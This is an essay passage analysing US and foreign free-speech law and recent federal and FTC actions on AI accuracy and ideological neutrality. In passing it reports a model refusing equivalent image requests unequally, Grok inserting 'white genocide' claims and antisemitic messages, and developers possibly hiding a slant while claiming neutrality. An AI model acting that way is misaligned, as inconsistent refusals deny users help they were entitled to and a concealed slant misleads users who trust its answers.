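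In his dissent in *United States v. Alvarez*, joined by Justices Scalia and Thomas, Alito (2012) would have upheld the original Stolen Valor Act. He argued that it reached only deliberate lies about facts that the speaker knew first-hand and that other people could nearly always check. It also applied equally to lies that flattered the military and lies that disparaged it.

### The warning that both sides shared

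Breyer and Alito disagreed over the law against lying about medals, but they agreed that it is too dangerous to let a government punish falsehoods on some subjects. Alito wrote that punishing falsehoods about history, religion, philosophy, the arts, the social sciences or other public questions would harm true speech too. He accepted that there are truths in these fields, but thought it "perilous to permit the state to be the arbiter of truth". Scholars sometimes agree on something that turns out to be wrong, he argued, so people must be able to challenge them without fear of reprisal. He also asked how certain it must be that a claim about history is false before a government may ban it, and who should decide.

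Breyer cited this passage with approval and added that such laws have often required courts to apply their strictest test. Five justices therefore endorsed the warning, and the other four went further by rejecting any general exception for falsehood.

Whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment is a question for the social sciences. A state that fined people for writing "a $15 minimum wage would eliminate no jobs" would therefore be imposing the kind of restriction that all nine justices in *Alvarez* distrusted, even if most economists thought the claim was wrong. A false statement about the current federal rate is closer to Alvarez's lie, because anyone can look up the rate. But after *Alvarez*, the state can't punish someone for knowingly misstating the rate just because the statement is false.

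### What fraud, defamation and perjury require

Some old laws punish false statements, but they require more than falsity. Each applies to a specific statement that a court can test, and requires that the statement caused or is likely to cause harm and that the speaker was at fault to some degree. The table gives an example of each law from the wage debate.

| Law | What the speaker must have said | Harm | Fault | Example |
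|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defamation | A false statement of fact about an identifiable person | Damage to that person's reputation | For public officials and public figures, the speaker knew it was false or recklessly ignored whether it was | "This economist invented her data on wages" |
| Fraud | A false statement of a fact that matters to the listener's decision | The listener relied on it and lost something | The speaker knew it was false and meant to mislead | Raising money for a wage study that does not exist |
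| Perjury | A false statement under oath that matters to the case | A threat to the integrity of the court's judgment | The speaker knew it was false | An economist testifies that she found no job losses when she had found many |

None of these laws gives a court reason to decide whether minimum-wage rises generally reduce employment. The claim that they do has no identifiable victim, and someone who repeats it in good faith has done nothing wrong even if it is false.

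The requirement of fault also protects people who are right. A newspaper that had to pay for every honest mistake about an official would leave out some true stories that it couldn't fully prove. To avoid this, the courts let some false statements go unpunished. The standard of "negligent falsehoods" that Evans and colleagues proposed for AI is much stricter. It would penalise a system for errors it should have recognised, while a politician suing a newspaper has to prove more than carelessness.

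Defamation law does not protect governments. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Alvarez, Part II.E*, a legal blog post, notes that under a 1964 ruling, a government may not punish false statements about an agency, as opposed to a particular official. The post favours a general exception for knowing falsehoods, under which Alvarez's conviction would have stood. Yet it too would limit prosecutions for lies about history or science, except in commercial advertising or attacks on specific living people.

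### Punishing only one side's falsehoods

A state that stays within these limits and bans only fraud could still discriminate by prosecuting fraudulent fundraisers who oppose a wage rise but not those who support one. The Supreme Court explained why the Constitution forbids this in a case about a burning cross.

In 1990, several teenagers in St. Paul, Minnesota, burned a home-made cross in a Black family's fenced yard, according to WashU's summary of *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul*. The city could have charged them with arson, but instead it used an ordinance against symbols, such as burning crosses, that arouse anger on the basis of race, colour, creed, religion or gender. Minnesota's highest court interpreted the ordinance as covering only "fighting words", insults likely to provoke immediate violence, which governments may ban.

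In *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously struck down a city ordinance. Justice Scalia's opinion, for five of the nine justices, held that a government may ban a category of speech because of the harm that makes it punishable, but may not use the ban to favour a side. In the opinion's example, a government may prohibit libel (written defamation) but may not prohibit only libel that criticises the government. Such a law would be unconstitutional even though every statement it punished would be false and damaging.

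This is the strongest answer in American law to the view that a rule against falsehood can't discriminate by viewpoint because false claims don't belong to one political side. A law that banned false claims that wage rises destroy jobs, but not false claims that they never do, would punish only false statements and still favour supporters of a rise. Facebook's published examples of banned vaccine claims were one-sided in the same way, since all of them made vaccines look worse than they are.

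Scalia allowed a government to restrict only part of a punishable category of speech if it chose that part for the same reason the whole category can be punished. For example, a state may regulate price advertising in one industry because fraud is more common there. A government could similarly try to defend a law against anti-vaccine fraud by arguing that this fraud kills more people. The defence would be more convincing if the law covered any medical fraud likely to cause death, including false promises that a dangerous drug is safe. If the law covered only criticism of vaccines, the government would be selecting speech by its message and using the danger as an excuse.

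### Unequal effects of an equal rule

A rule that applies to both sides may still affect one of them more. A Massachusetts law made it a crime to stand on a public road or sidewalk within 35 feet of an abortion clinic's entrance. Nearly everyone it kept away opposed abortion, including Eleanor McCullen, who tried to talk to women on their way in.

In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a law creating buffer zones around abortion clinics was neutral, because whether people broke it depended on where they stood, not on what they said. Faegre Drinker (2014), a law firm, quotes the Court's central point that a neutral law does not count as a restriction on content just because it "may disproportionately affect speech on certain topics". The law exempted clinic employees, who might have used the zone to speak in favour of abortion. But there was no evidence that any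 clinic had authorised them to do so, and if one did, opponents could challenge the zone around that clinic.

First Amendment Encyclopedia's *McCullen v. Coakley (2014)* notes that all nine justices still found the law unconstitutional, although they disagreed sharply about whether it was neutral. The five in the majority thought it was neutral but restricted far more speech than it needed to, so a neutral law can still be unconstitutional if it is too broad.

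*McCullen* supports the point that a fact-checking filter doesn't discriminate just because it flags 30 of one side's claims and 10 of the other's. Under American law, discrimination depends mainly on a rule's aim and how officials apply it, and a lopsided effect is at most a clue about these. But a rule against falsehood can't be enforced without examining what people said, whereas a police officer could enforce the Massachusetts law's 35-foot line without listening to anyone. A government's truth rule would therefore depend on content and would normally face a stricter test than the Massachusetts law did.

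### A ban that followed the medical consensus

The cases discussed so far leave open what happens when a government takes one side because the experts do. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that question in *Chiles v. Salazar*, decided eight to one on 31 March 2026.

In 2019 Colorado banned licensed counsellors from practising conversion therapy on minors. The law defined conversion therapy as any attempt to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity. It expressly allowed counsellors to offer acceptance and support, and to help someone undergoing gender transition. A counsellor who broke the law could face a fine, probation or the loss of her licence. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who only talks with her clients, wanted to help young people who asked to reduce same-sex attraction or become comfortable with their sex. She did not object to the ban on physical methods such as electric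 shocks.

Colorado relied on the medical consensus. The American Psychological Association had found no evidence that therapy in childhood changes adult sexual orientation, and former patients reported depression, guilt and suicidal thoughts. Bloomberg Government's *Liberal Bloc Splits in Supreme Court’s Conversion Therapy Ruling* reports that the American Medical Association also opposes conversion therapy. The lower courts treated the law as a regulation of medical treatment that affected speech only incidentally, so they asked only whether it was a rational way to pursue a legitimate purpose, and found that it was.

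Justice Gorsuch's majority opinion rejected this argument. He wrote that Chiles only talks with her clients, and that a state can't turn talk into conduct by calling it a treatment. The law also let her express one view of a client's sexuality but not the other. It therefore had to pass strict scrutiny, meaning the state must prove that it is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The justices sent the case back to the lower courts to apply that test. Howe (2026), in *Supreme Court sides with therapist in challenge to Colorado’s ban*, reads the opinion as a strong hint that the law will fail.

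Gorsuch answered the argument from consensus by pointing out that the American Psychiatric Association listed homosexuality as a mental disorder in 1952. A law from that era forbidding counsellors to affirm gay clients would have matched expert opinion, as Colorado's law did, and on Colorado's reasoning courts would probably have upheld it. "Medical consensus, too, is not static", he wrote, and he argued that the views most practitioners hold now can't limit what they may say later.

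He also explained why malpractice law is different, even though it can also punish what a professional says. A patient who sues must prove that the professional broke a duty of care and that this caused an injury. Colorado could punish Chiles without showing that she had hurt anyone. The difference is again harm. A state may make a therapist pay for the damage her advice causes, but it needs a much stronger justification to ban the advice itself.

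### Kagan's mirror-image test

Kagan, joined by Justice Sotomayor, agreed with Gorsuch and proposed comparing Colorado's law with its opposite, a ban on therapy that affirms a young person's orientation or identity. The First Amendment would apply to both laws in the same way, because each would silence one side of a debate and help the other. Anyone who would object to the opposite ban on free-speech grounds therefore has to object to Colorado's law too.

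Courts have sometimes applied a less strict test to laws that restrict speech by subject without favouring a side, when there is no realistic danger that the government is suppressing ideas. She thought this test might be right for many rules about what doctors and counsellors say, but left the question for another case. Her examples were state rules listed in the dissent, including a Kansas rule against guaranteeing that a treatment will cure the patient. That rule would apply equally to a therapist who promised to change a boy's orientation and to one who promised that accepting it would end his depression.

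### Jackson's dissent and later criticism

Justice Jackson thought viewpoint neutrality was the wrong test for medical regulation. States set standards of care because some treatments are better than others, so those standards have to favor some views over others. She argued that a state can forbid a dietician to tell an anorexic patient to eat less without also forbidding advice to eat more. She expected officials to favor some views even when they applied neutral-sounding rules. For instance, a licensing board has to decide what a therapist should have said before it can discipline the therapist for failing to serve a client's "best interests".

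In her view, debate about medicine belongs in papers, speeches and research, and Chiles remained free to take part in it and even to tell patients what she thought of conversion therapy. But a patient in a consulting room can't weigh up the medical literature and relies on the professional's competence. If the consensus changed, the legislature could change the law.

Jackson is right that nobody would want a neutral rule for the dietician. Her position is weaker against Gorsuch's example from 1952. She would have courts suspect censorship when a law departs substantially from medical consensus, but a ban on affirming gay clients in 1955 would have passed her test because it matched the consensus. Until doctors changed their minds and the law was repealed, it would have kept counsellors from offering the help that doctors now recommend. The majority has the opposite problem. If a state has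 to wait for proof of injury, some young people will get hurt first, and it may be hard to prove that a conversation caused a depression.

Critics of the ruling have focused on this danger. In *Chiles v. Salazar*, written for an Oxford human-rights site, law professor Bard (2026) borrows Jackson's phrase "dangerous can of worms" for her title and describes the decision as a threat to states' ability to protect children. First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Chiles v. Salazar (2026)* reports that the American Psychological Association worries about the ruling's effect on the regulation of therapy. By contrast, Bloomberg Government's opinion article *Doctors Can’t Be Made to Check Their Judgment at Exam Room Door* argues that patients also benefit when professionals can speak their minds.

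The next disputes may be about vaccines. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, Children's Health Defense, an anti-vaccine organisation, praised the *Chiles* decision. It is suing medical boards in California and Washington over their policies on doctors who spread misinformation about COVID-19. Under *Chiles*, it has a good argument if a board punishes doctors only for criticising vaccines, but a weaker one if the board punishes any doctor whose careless advice injures a patient, whether the advice was to refuse a vaccine or to take one despite a known allergy.

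### Germany and India

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reached a different conclusion on historical falsehoods. In 1991 a far-right party planned a meeting in Munich with the British writer David Irving. The city allowed it on condition that the organisers stop speakers from denying the persecution of Jews under the Nazis. The party complained that this violated its freedom of opinion, and in April 1994 the court ruled against the party.

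The court distinguished opinions from factual claims. German law protects an opinion whether or not it has any basis. It protects factual claims because people need facts to form opinions, so it doesn't protect a claim that the speaker knows is false or that others have proved false. Eyewitnesses, documents, criminal trials and historians had all established that the persecution took place. When a speaker mixes fact and opinion so closely that separating them would distort the meaning, the court treats the whole as opinion. Even then, the law could restrict the denial because it gravely insults Jews living in Germany.

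Three months earlier, by contrast, the same court had held that a book denying Germany's guilt for the Second World War was opinion, however weak its case. It reasoned that blame for a war is a matter of judgement that nobody can reduce to facts.

The German approach resembles the view that the answer depends on the kind of claim. It addresses Alito's question about certainty by requiring overwhelming proof, and claims about how a $15 minimum wage affects jobs would fall far short of that standard. But German judges still have to decide when proof is overwhelming, and Alito did not want any government to have that power. An American court would probably reject the Munich condition because it restricted one view of a historical event and did not require proof of harm to a particular person.

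In April 2023 India's government tried to give itself that power by amending its internet rules so that a government fact-check unit could mark online content about the central government's business as "fake or false or misleading". Platforms that left marked content up risked losing their legal immunity for what users post. The comedian Kunal Kamra and several media organisations challenged the rule in the Bombay High Court. Two judges disagreed about the rule in January 2024, and in September a third, Justice Chandurkar, sided with the judge who wanted to strike it down.

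Chandurkar found the words "fake or false or misleading" too vague, since the rule did not define them. He saw no good reason to check online content when the same words in a printed newspaper would not be checked. He also denied that the state has a duty to ensure citizens receive only information its own unit has not called false. The judge he agreed with had objected that the government would be deciding cases about itself. The Indian rule is close to the American example of banning only libel critical of the government. It didn't mention criticism, but a ministry is more likely to call an unflattering story misleading than a flattering one.

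### Trying the tests on a draft rule

These decisions suggest questions to ask when writing a truth rule for any institution. The table applies these questions to four rules about the minimum wage.

| Draft rule | How it fares |
|---|---|
| "Say nothing false about the minimum wage." | It treats both sides alike, but requires no harm or fault and covers disputed social science, as *Alvarez* warns. |
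| "Do not claim that wage rises destroy jobs." | It fails the mirror-image test, and *R.A.V.* would condemn it even if the claim were always false. |
| "Do not contradict the Labor Department's figures." | It lets a government body judge claims about its own work, as the Indian rule did. |
| "Do not invent a study to raise money." | It concerns a checkable statement, a recognisable harm and a deliberate act, and it applies to every side. |

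The mirror-image test needs care when a rule is about facts. The mirror image of "do not say that vaccines cause autism" is "do not say that vaccines don't cause autism", but the evidence supports only the claim that they don't. A defender of truth as a neutral standard would say that the test treats truth and falsehood as equal opinions, but the defender can still pass it by writing a more general rule, such as "do not overstate or understate the known risks of a medicine". Someone who thinks vaccines are dangerous and someone who thinks they are safe could both accept that wording before anyone looked at the evidence, which would then determine who had broken the rule. If whoever writes the rule can't find general wording that still covers the claim, they may care more about the opinion than about its accuracy.

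Even a well-worded rule can be enforced with bias, as Breyer's example of the pacifist shows. The mirror-image test should therefore cover individual cases as well as the rule's wording. For each claim caught by the rule, a developer could find an equally false and equally harmful claim from the other side and check that the rule catches it too.

### Where a private developer differs

The First Amendment does not bind a company that trains a chatbot, and some of the reasons behind the doctrine don't fit one either.

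Kennedy argued that the remedy for a false statement is a true one. A chatbot that tells a user vaccines don't cause autism is giving this kind of reply, and the user can still believe and say what she likes. So unlike the Stolen Valor Act, a developer who trains a model to correct errors doesn't punish false speech. Refusing to help with a disputed argument is closer to a restriction, though a much milder one than a criminal penalty.

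The requirement of fault is also hard to apply to model training. Courts excuse honest mistakes so that people won't become afraid to speak. Heavy penalties for errors during training can similarly teach a model to withhold answers it would have got right. The nearest equivalent to an honest mistake is a false answer that matches the model's own estimate of the truth. A developer could penalise such answers less than lies, but would need a reliable way to tell them apart, which lie detectors for models don't yet provide.

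The biggest difference is the relationship between the speaker and the listener. The majority in *Chiles* was protecting a human being's right to express her views, which a model answering a health question doesn't have. The parent who asked is in much the same position as the patient in Jackson's dissent, who wants competent advice and can't check it against the literature. Jackson's dissent is the better guide for answers a model gives in its own voice, as long as the standard of competence is based on the evidence and not on the latest agency position. The model should give the best-supported answer, even though this means taking a side.

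The majority's reasoning fits better when a user asks for help making her own case, because the speech is then hers. A restaurant owner who wants an essay against a wage rise should get the same quality of help as a union organiser who wants one in favour. A developer who refuses to help one of them because economists tend to disagree would be making Colorado's argument with a weaker expert consensus than Colorado had.

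## Government demands that AI be accurate and neutral

American officials can rarely punish a false or slanted statement, but they have other ways to influence what chatbots tell people. They can refuse to buy a model, treat a hidden slant as false advertising, or regulate the decisions companies make with AI. Since 2025, federal and state governments have tried all three.

Whoever enforces an accuracy rule has to decide what is accurate. Another useful consideration is whether a government of the other party would have written the same rule. This extends the mirror-image test from *Chiles* to the people who write the rules.

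### What the federal government will buy

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles.

"Truth-seeking" means that a model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritizes "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and indicates uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means that a model is a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate its answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

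The demand for truth-seeking requires a model to be accurate and to match its confidence to the evidence. A model would violate it by telling an official that a $15 minimum wage will certainly destroy jobs, or certainly won't.

The demand for neutrality mostly concerns what developers intend, because it forbids them to slant a model *intentionally*. Many of the models in earlier tests leaned left, but that might not break the rule if nobody intended it. The rule may be hard to enforce because officials can't see a developer's intentions.

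The details come from the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how federal agencies spend money. Its director, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies what to request from vendors. This memo, known as M-26-04, sets a minimum for every purchase of a language model:

- a policy on acceptable uses
- a summary of the model, its training or its data, often with test results
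- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the two principles.

An agency that plans a riskier use can ask for more, such as the system prompt, a description of the content filters, or the results of tests with paired political prompts. It can also ask what the vendor changed to comply with the rules of any government other than the federal one, including US states. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the memo expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

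The memo does not list settled facts or set a passing score for bias. Vendors therefore do not have to satisfy an official definition of truth, but an official can also accept weak evidence from one company and reject similar evidence from another.

### How agencies have applied the order in 2026

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to the department's purchasing staff dated 8 May, put the memo into effect immediately. Staff must add a clause on the two principles to new contracts in which AI plays a predominant part. A vendor that doesn't comply can lose its payment or its contract. The letter also calls for independent testing and for checks on whether a model's behaviour drifts. For now, it excludes the management contracts under which outside organisations run most of the department's laboratories.

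The same letter defines algorithmic bias as "systematic prejudice or unfairness in AI outcomes", which concerns effects rather than aims. If a model corrects one side more often only because that side makes more false claims, its developer hasn't violated the order, but an official could still call the outcome unfair. The letter doesn't specify which idea of bias takes precedence.

In June 2026 the government proposed a purchasing rule with similar terms for contractors across the government. *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026) quotes the central clause. The table compares the clause's wording on neutrality with that of the order and the memo.

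| Document | Dogma named as an example | Exception for judgments that users request or can easily see |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | DEI | Yes |
| Budget office memo, December 2025 | None | Yes |
| Proposed purchasing rule, June 2026 | None | Not in the quoted clause |

Removing the reference to DEI made the wording more even-handed, but removing the exception could cause problems because government lawyers often need one-sided text. For example, a Labor Department lawyer preparing for trial might ask a model for the best case against the department's own wage rule. If the vendor were accused of bias, it could reply that the lawyer introduced the slant, but a clear exception would make that argument unnecessary.

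### Do the order's examples take a side?

The order gives three examples of biased AI. One model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and the American Founding Fathers, when users asked for pictures. Another refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for people of other races. A third asserted that nobody should "misgender" a person even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

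Each complaint has some merit. The pictures were inaccurate, the refusals treated equivalent requests differently, and the answer about misgendering stated an extreme moral judgment as if it were settled. But all three errors offend conservatives, and the order doesn't mention Grok's errors of the opposite kind. In May 2025, Grok inserted claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations, and its antisemitic messages appeared about two weeks before Trump signed the order.

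The order's definition of DEI is a bigger problem than its examples. It lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that distort AI, but both involve factual claims as well as political ones. In one experiment, economists sent about 83,000 fictitious job applications to big American employers. Employers contacted applicants with distinctively Black names about two percentage points less often than equally qualified applicants with distinctively white names. People can disagree about whether to call this "systemic racism", but a truth-seeking model should still report the result. An official who relied on the order's definition could treat that answer as ideological.

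When Trump signed the order, he said that Americans don't want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). A vendor that heard this would probably check its model more carefully for left-wing slant than for right-wing slant, even though the order's two principles apply to both.

A Democratic president could keep the two principles and replace the text around them. The new preamble might cite Grok and list "climate denial" as a dogma. The budget office's memo would need fewer changes because its version of the principles doesn't name any ideology.

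### Why a buyer has more freedom than a regulator

A government that buys a chatbot is choosing a tool for its own staff, much as it might hire an economist who writes clearly and keeps politics out of her reports. A vendor that loses the sale can still offer the same model to everyone else. But a regulator that bans models with a certain slant takes them away from people who want them.

Even strong critics of the Trump administration's AI policy accept this distinction. The advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) write that the order "may well be permissible" for models the government buys. Under the order itself, the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market.

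The government's freedom as a buyer has limits. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court objected that the requirement controlled what the groups said outside the programme the government was paying for. By the same reasoning, the Labor Department could demand a neutral model for its own economists, but it probably couldn't make the developer change the version it sells to restaurant owners.

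The government's version of a model may be hard to separate from the public's. A developer can cheaply write a separate system prompt for government users, but training a second model costs far more. If federal contracts are valuable enough, a developer may train one model to satisfy officials and sell it to everybody. The government would then have influenced the model the public uses without regulating it.

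### The argument that hidden slant deceives consumers

In December 2025, Trump signed a second executive order, number 14365, which concerned the private market. It gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, 90 days to publish a policy statement explaining when federal law overrides state laws that require "alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models" (quoted in Moriarty, 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*).

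The FTC published a proposal on 1 July 2026, nearly four months late, after a 2–0 vote. It relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, sets out the theory, which has five steps:

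1. AI companies tell consumers, directly or by implication, that their systems try to give the most accurate and useful answers they can.
2. Reasonable consumers therefore expect this.
3. A company that secretly trains its model to put an ideological aim ahead of accuracy misleads them.
4. The deception matters, because consumers rely on the answers.
5. The company therefore breaks the law, whatever its motive.

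The FTC's example is a developer who secretly trains a model to distort its answers to factual questions in order to correct supposed "historical injustices". Ordinary hallucinations don't count, because they come from the limits of the technology, not from a decision to mislead.

The proposal would leave companies free to choose a slant, since a company could avoid liability by disclosing its model's aims. A sentence in the terms of service would probably not be enough. The further the model departs from what users expect, the more prominent and persistent the notice would have to be. Gab might already meet this standard because it advertises its chatbot Arya as conservative, but a company that called an equally slanted chatbot neutral would not.

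According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC considers a company's motives "irrelevant", so a company that distorted its model's answers to obey a state law would still be guilty of deception. The FTC infers that federal law overrides any state law requiring such a distortion, even though the FTC Act does not say so.

### What have AI companies promised?

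The theory requires companies to have made a promise that the FTC can check. Its evidence includes xAI's description of Grok as "truth-seeking" and Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure". Szóka and colleagues, who work for a technology think tank, call such phrases puffery, meaning sales talk too vague to prove false. The FTC has long declined to act against puffery.

They also cite a 2004 complaint from the other side of politics, in which the progressive group MoveOn asked the FTC to investigate Fox News for using the slogan "Fair and Balanced". Like the FTC's present theory, the complaint alleged that a company had promised fairness but misled customers with slanted content. The FTC's chairman, Timothy Muris, who was appointed by a Republican president, declined because he saw no way to assess the complaint "without evaluating the content of the news at issue".

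Szóka and colleagues conclude that the FTC can't police promises of accuracy without policing accuracy itself. This is true of a promise that a model is "truth-seeking", but companies can also make promises about how they train a model. Suppose a developer advertises that it doesn't favour either side on the minimum wage, while its written instructions tell labellers to mark down any answer that mentions job losses. The FTC could use those instructions to prove the advertisement false, without deciding whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment.

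The example about historical injustices is harder. Unless the developer had admitted the distortion in its records, the FTC would have to establish the historical facts before it could show that the model had distorted them.

A federal court drew a similar line in 2020, in a case about a book offering a diabetes treatment. The court let the FTC challenge the claim that the treatment had "nothing to do with changing your diet", because part of the treatment was about diet. It also let the FTC challenge the claim that science had proved the treatment, because there was no evidence that anyone had tested it. But the court refused to judge whether the treatment worked, and left that debate to doctors.

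The FTC's evidence about what consumers expect is thin. The agency says people accept AI answers without further checking more than 90% of the time, citing an Anthropic report in which 8.7% of users checked facts and claims that mattered. Szóka and colleagues reply that people may not check because they are busy. Many requests, such as shortening an email, also give users nothing to check. Researchers could survey people directly about whether they expect a chatbot to be free of political aims, and whether they would switch if they learned it wasn't.

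ICLE, a research centre that favours light regulation, adds that the major companies warn users about errors in their terms. This objection is weaker, because someone who knows that a chatbot makes mistakes may still assume that nobody designed them to favour one party.

### What *Moody v. NetChoice* allows

Even a well-supported theory of deception has to overcome *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision. Florida and Texas had passed laws restricting how large social-media companies moderate what users post. Texas, for example, barred them from removing or demoting posts based on viewpoint. Supporters of the laws believed the companies were suppressing conservatives.

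The justices returned both cases to the lower courts, which hadn't considered everything the laws might cover. A majority also explained why Texas probably couldn't apply its law to a service like Facebook's main feed. A company that selects, ranks and labels posts is making editorial choices, as a newspaper does, and the First Amendment protects those choices. Texas wanted to correct what it saw as a skewed mix of opinions, but the Court held that a government may not regulate speech for that purpose, and that it is not a government's job "to 'un-bias' what it thinks biased".

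The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026) argues that AI developers make the same kind of choice. It points to OpenAI's Model Spec, which tells ChatGPT what to avoid and which sources to use for factual questions. Developers have a good case when they can point to a written decision like this, but a weaker one when the model picked up a lean in pretraining that nobody chose.

*Moody* does not fully settle such cases. The majority did not decide how the First Amendment applies to feeds that respond only to what users do online. Justice Barrett, who joined the majority, questioned whether a company makes an expressive choice when it leaves content decisions to an AI tool.

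The FTC's proposal is hard to reconcile with this reasoning because it exempts accidental errors and targets deliberate slant, which is what most resembles an editor's choice. The FTC's best reply is that it would punish the false advertisement, not the slant itself. *Moody* wasn't about advertising, so it doesn't protect the developer who lied about the instructions to labellers. *Moody* is a much bigger obstacle if the FTC treats a general claim to be accurate as a promise to have no political aims, because every slanted answer would then become evidence of fraud.

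### Supporters and critics of the proposal

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a national security think tank, is among the proposal's supporters. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) calls the proposal an important step but argues that the FTC should also cover foreign influence. State-controlled media publish a lot and are usually free to read, so models learn from them and cite them often. FDD wants companies to tell users when an answer relies heavily on media that a hostile government controls.

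This is easier to enforce than a rule against ideology, since an official can often establish who owns a news outlet without judging its articles. Politics would still affect which governments count as hostile. FDD lists Turkey and Qatar with China, Russia and Iran as countries that try to influence models, although Turkey belongs to NATO and Qatar hosts an American air base.

ICLE supports a uniform national policy on AI and agrees that the FTC may act against false advertising. But it asks for substantial changes to the proposal, which gives companies little practical guidance and hardly discusses free speech. ICLE knows of no state AI law that makes it impossible to obey both the state and the FTC.

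Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF want the FTC to withdraw the proposal. They compare it to a policy under which a federal agency decides that a newspaper has put ideology ahead of accuracy, then makes it either change its editorial practices or print a prominent warning. The comparison is strong because newspapers also claim to report the truth, though newspaper readers can spot a slant more easily than chatbot users can.

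The three groups also object that the FTC is already targeting one political side. Besides "historical injustices", the proposal warns that companies may sacrifice accuracy to "so-called 'equity'". It gives no example of a company hiding a conservative aim. A later Commission could use the same theory against a model it considered wrong about climate science or vaccines, and the groups promise to oppose that too.

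They think letting developers escape through disclosure makes things worse. Suppose a developer tells its model to mention both job losses and higher earnings whenever a user asks about the minimum wage, because it thinks this makes the answers more accurate. If the FTC thought the instruction was ideological, the developer would have to announce that it puts other aims ahead of accuracy, which it doesn't believe. Courts let governments require factual, uncontroversial statements about products, but seldom statements like this.

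As an alternative, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF suggest that the law could require companies to publish existing facts, such as a model's system prompt. They cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants favoured at least some openness about system prompts. If a prompt told a model to play down job losses, publishing it would reveal that instruction without anyone having to agree that it was biased. A slant could still come from labellers or pretraining, which the prompt wouldn't show.

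The attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia, none of them a Republican, dispute the idea that a model is neutral until somebody interferes with it. In a letter from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026), they point out that training data and developers' instructions already contain biases, so correcting a model may make it more accurate. They agree with the FTC that consumers rely on what AI companies say, and that governments may hold companies to their statements.

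They also question the exemption for hallucinations, because developers may eventually be able to prevent them. Developers can already prevent some, since some leading models guess far less than others. A company that advertised accuracy while training its model to guess confidently might mislead more people than one with a hidden political aim.

The comment period for the FTC's proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) ended on 31 July 2026. The federal record still listed the statement as a proposal at the end of August, and no final version appears to have followed. A final statement would tell companies how the FTC reads the law, but it would not bind the courts, so the FTC would still have to win a case. The proposal could influence developers before any case is brought, since a company that fears an investigation may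 avoid any answer that officials might call ideological.

### xAI's case against Colorado

The state law that the FTC criticises most, passed by Colorado in 2024, concerns decisions rather than conversation. It was the first broad American law on algorithmic discrimination, and it covered AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home, medical care or a place in education. According to LexisNexis' *Trump Administration's Challenge to CO's AI Law & More* (2026), developers would have had to disclose information about their systems and reduce the risk of discrimination.

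xAI sued on 9 April 2026. It argued that an AI model is protected expression and that the law would force Grok to give answers that match Colorado's views on diversity and fairness. ChatAI's *xAI vs. Colorado* quotes the company's complaint, which calls the law an attempt to embed "the State's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems".

This claim is weak when a company uses AI to make a decision about someone. If a bank used Grok to decide loan applications, the state would be regulating how the bank treats applicants. The ACLU points out that discrimination in lending or hiring is conduct, which governments may ban even though people use words to carry it out. The claim is stronger for ordinary conversation. The 2024 law exempted chatbots that only give information, provided the company's rules for users prohibited "discriminatory or harmful" content. By setting this condition,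 the state influences what a chatbot may say.

The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) describes this as apparently the first federal attempt to overturn a state AI law since Executive Order 14365. The department argued that Colorado's law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. It said that requiring developers to prevent unintended differences between groups would push them to discriminate by race and sex, and it objected that the law allowed some discrimination intended to increase diversity.

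The government therefore did not have to endorse xAI's argument about speech. That argument would be inconvenient for the FTC, because if Grok's design is protected expression, the Constitution restrains federal officials who dislike the political slant of a model's answers, just as it restrains Colorado.

Both the FTC and the Justice Department worry that preventing unequal outcomes makes AI less accurate. This can happen when groups differ in how many people are qualified. Suppose an employer's tool assesses 100 men and 100 women, and 60 of the men and 50 of the women would do the job well. A perfectly accurate tool would recommend those 60 men and 50 women. A tool that recommended equal numbers of men and women would be wrong about at least ten people.

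But a tool has no direct measure of who would do the job well. It learns from records, perhaps from managers' past ratings. If the managers had underrated ten good women, the correct answer would be 60 of each, and a tool that recommended 60 men and 50 women would repeat their mistake. In a real example from the ACLU, LinkedIn's software promoted men over women partly because men pursued jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified. As with fact-checking filters, unequal totals alone don't show whether the cause is the tool's errors or real differences between the groups.

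Colorado's law covered only *unlawful* differences between groups, so it did not require equal numbers. American discrimination law usually lets an employer keep a test that affects groups unequally if the test measures what the job requires.

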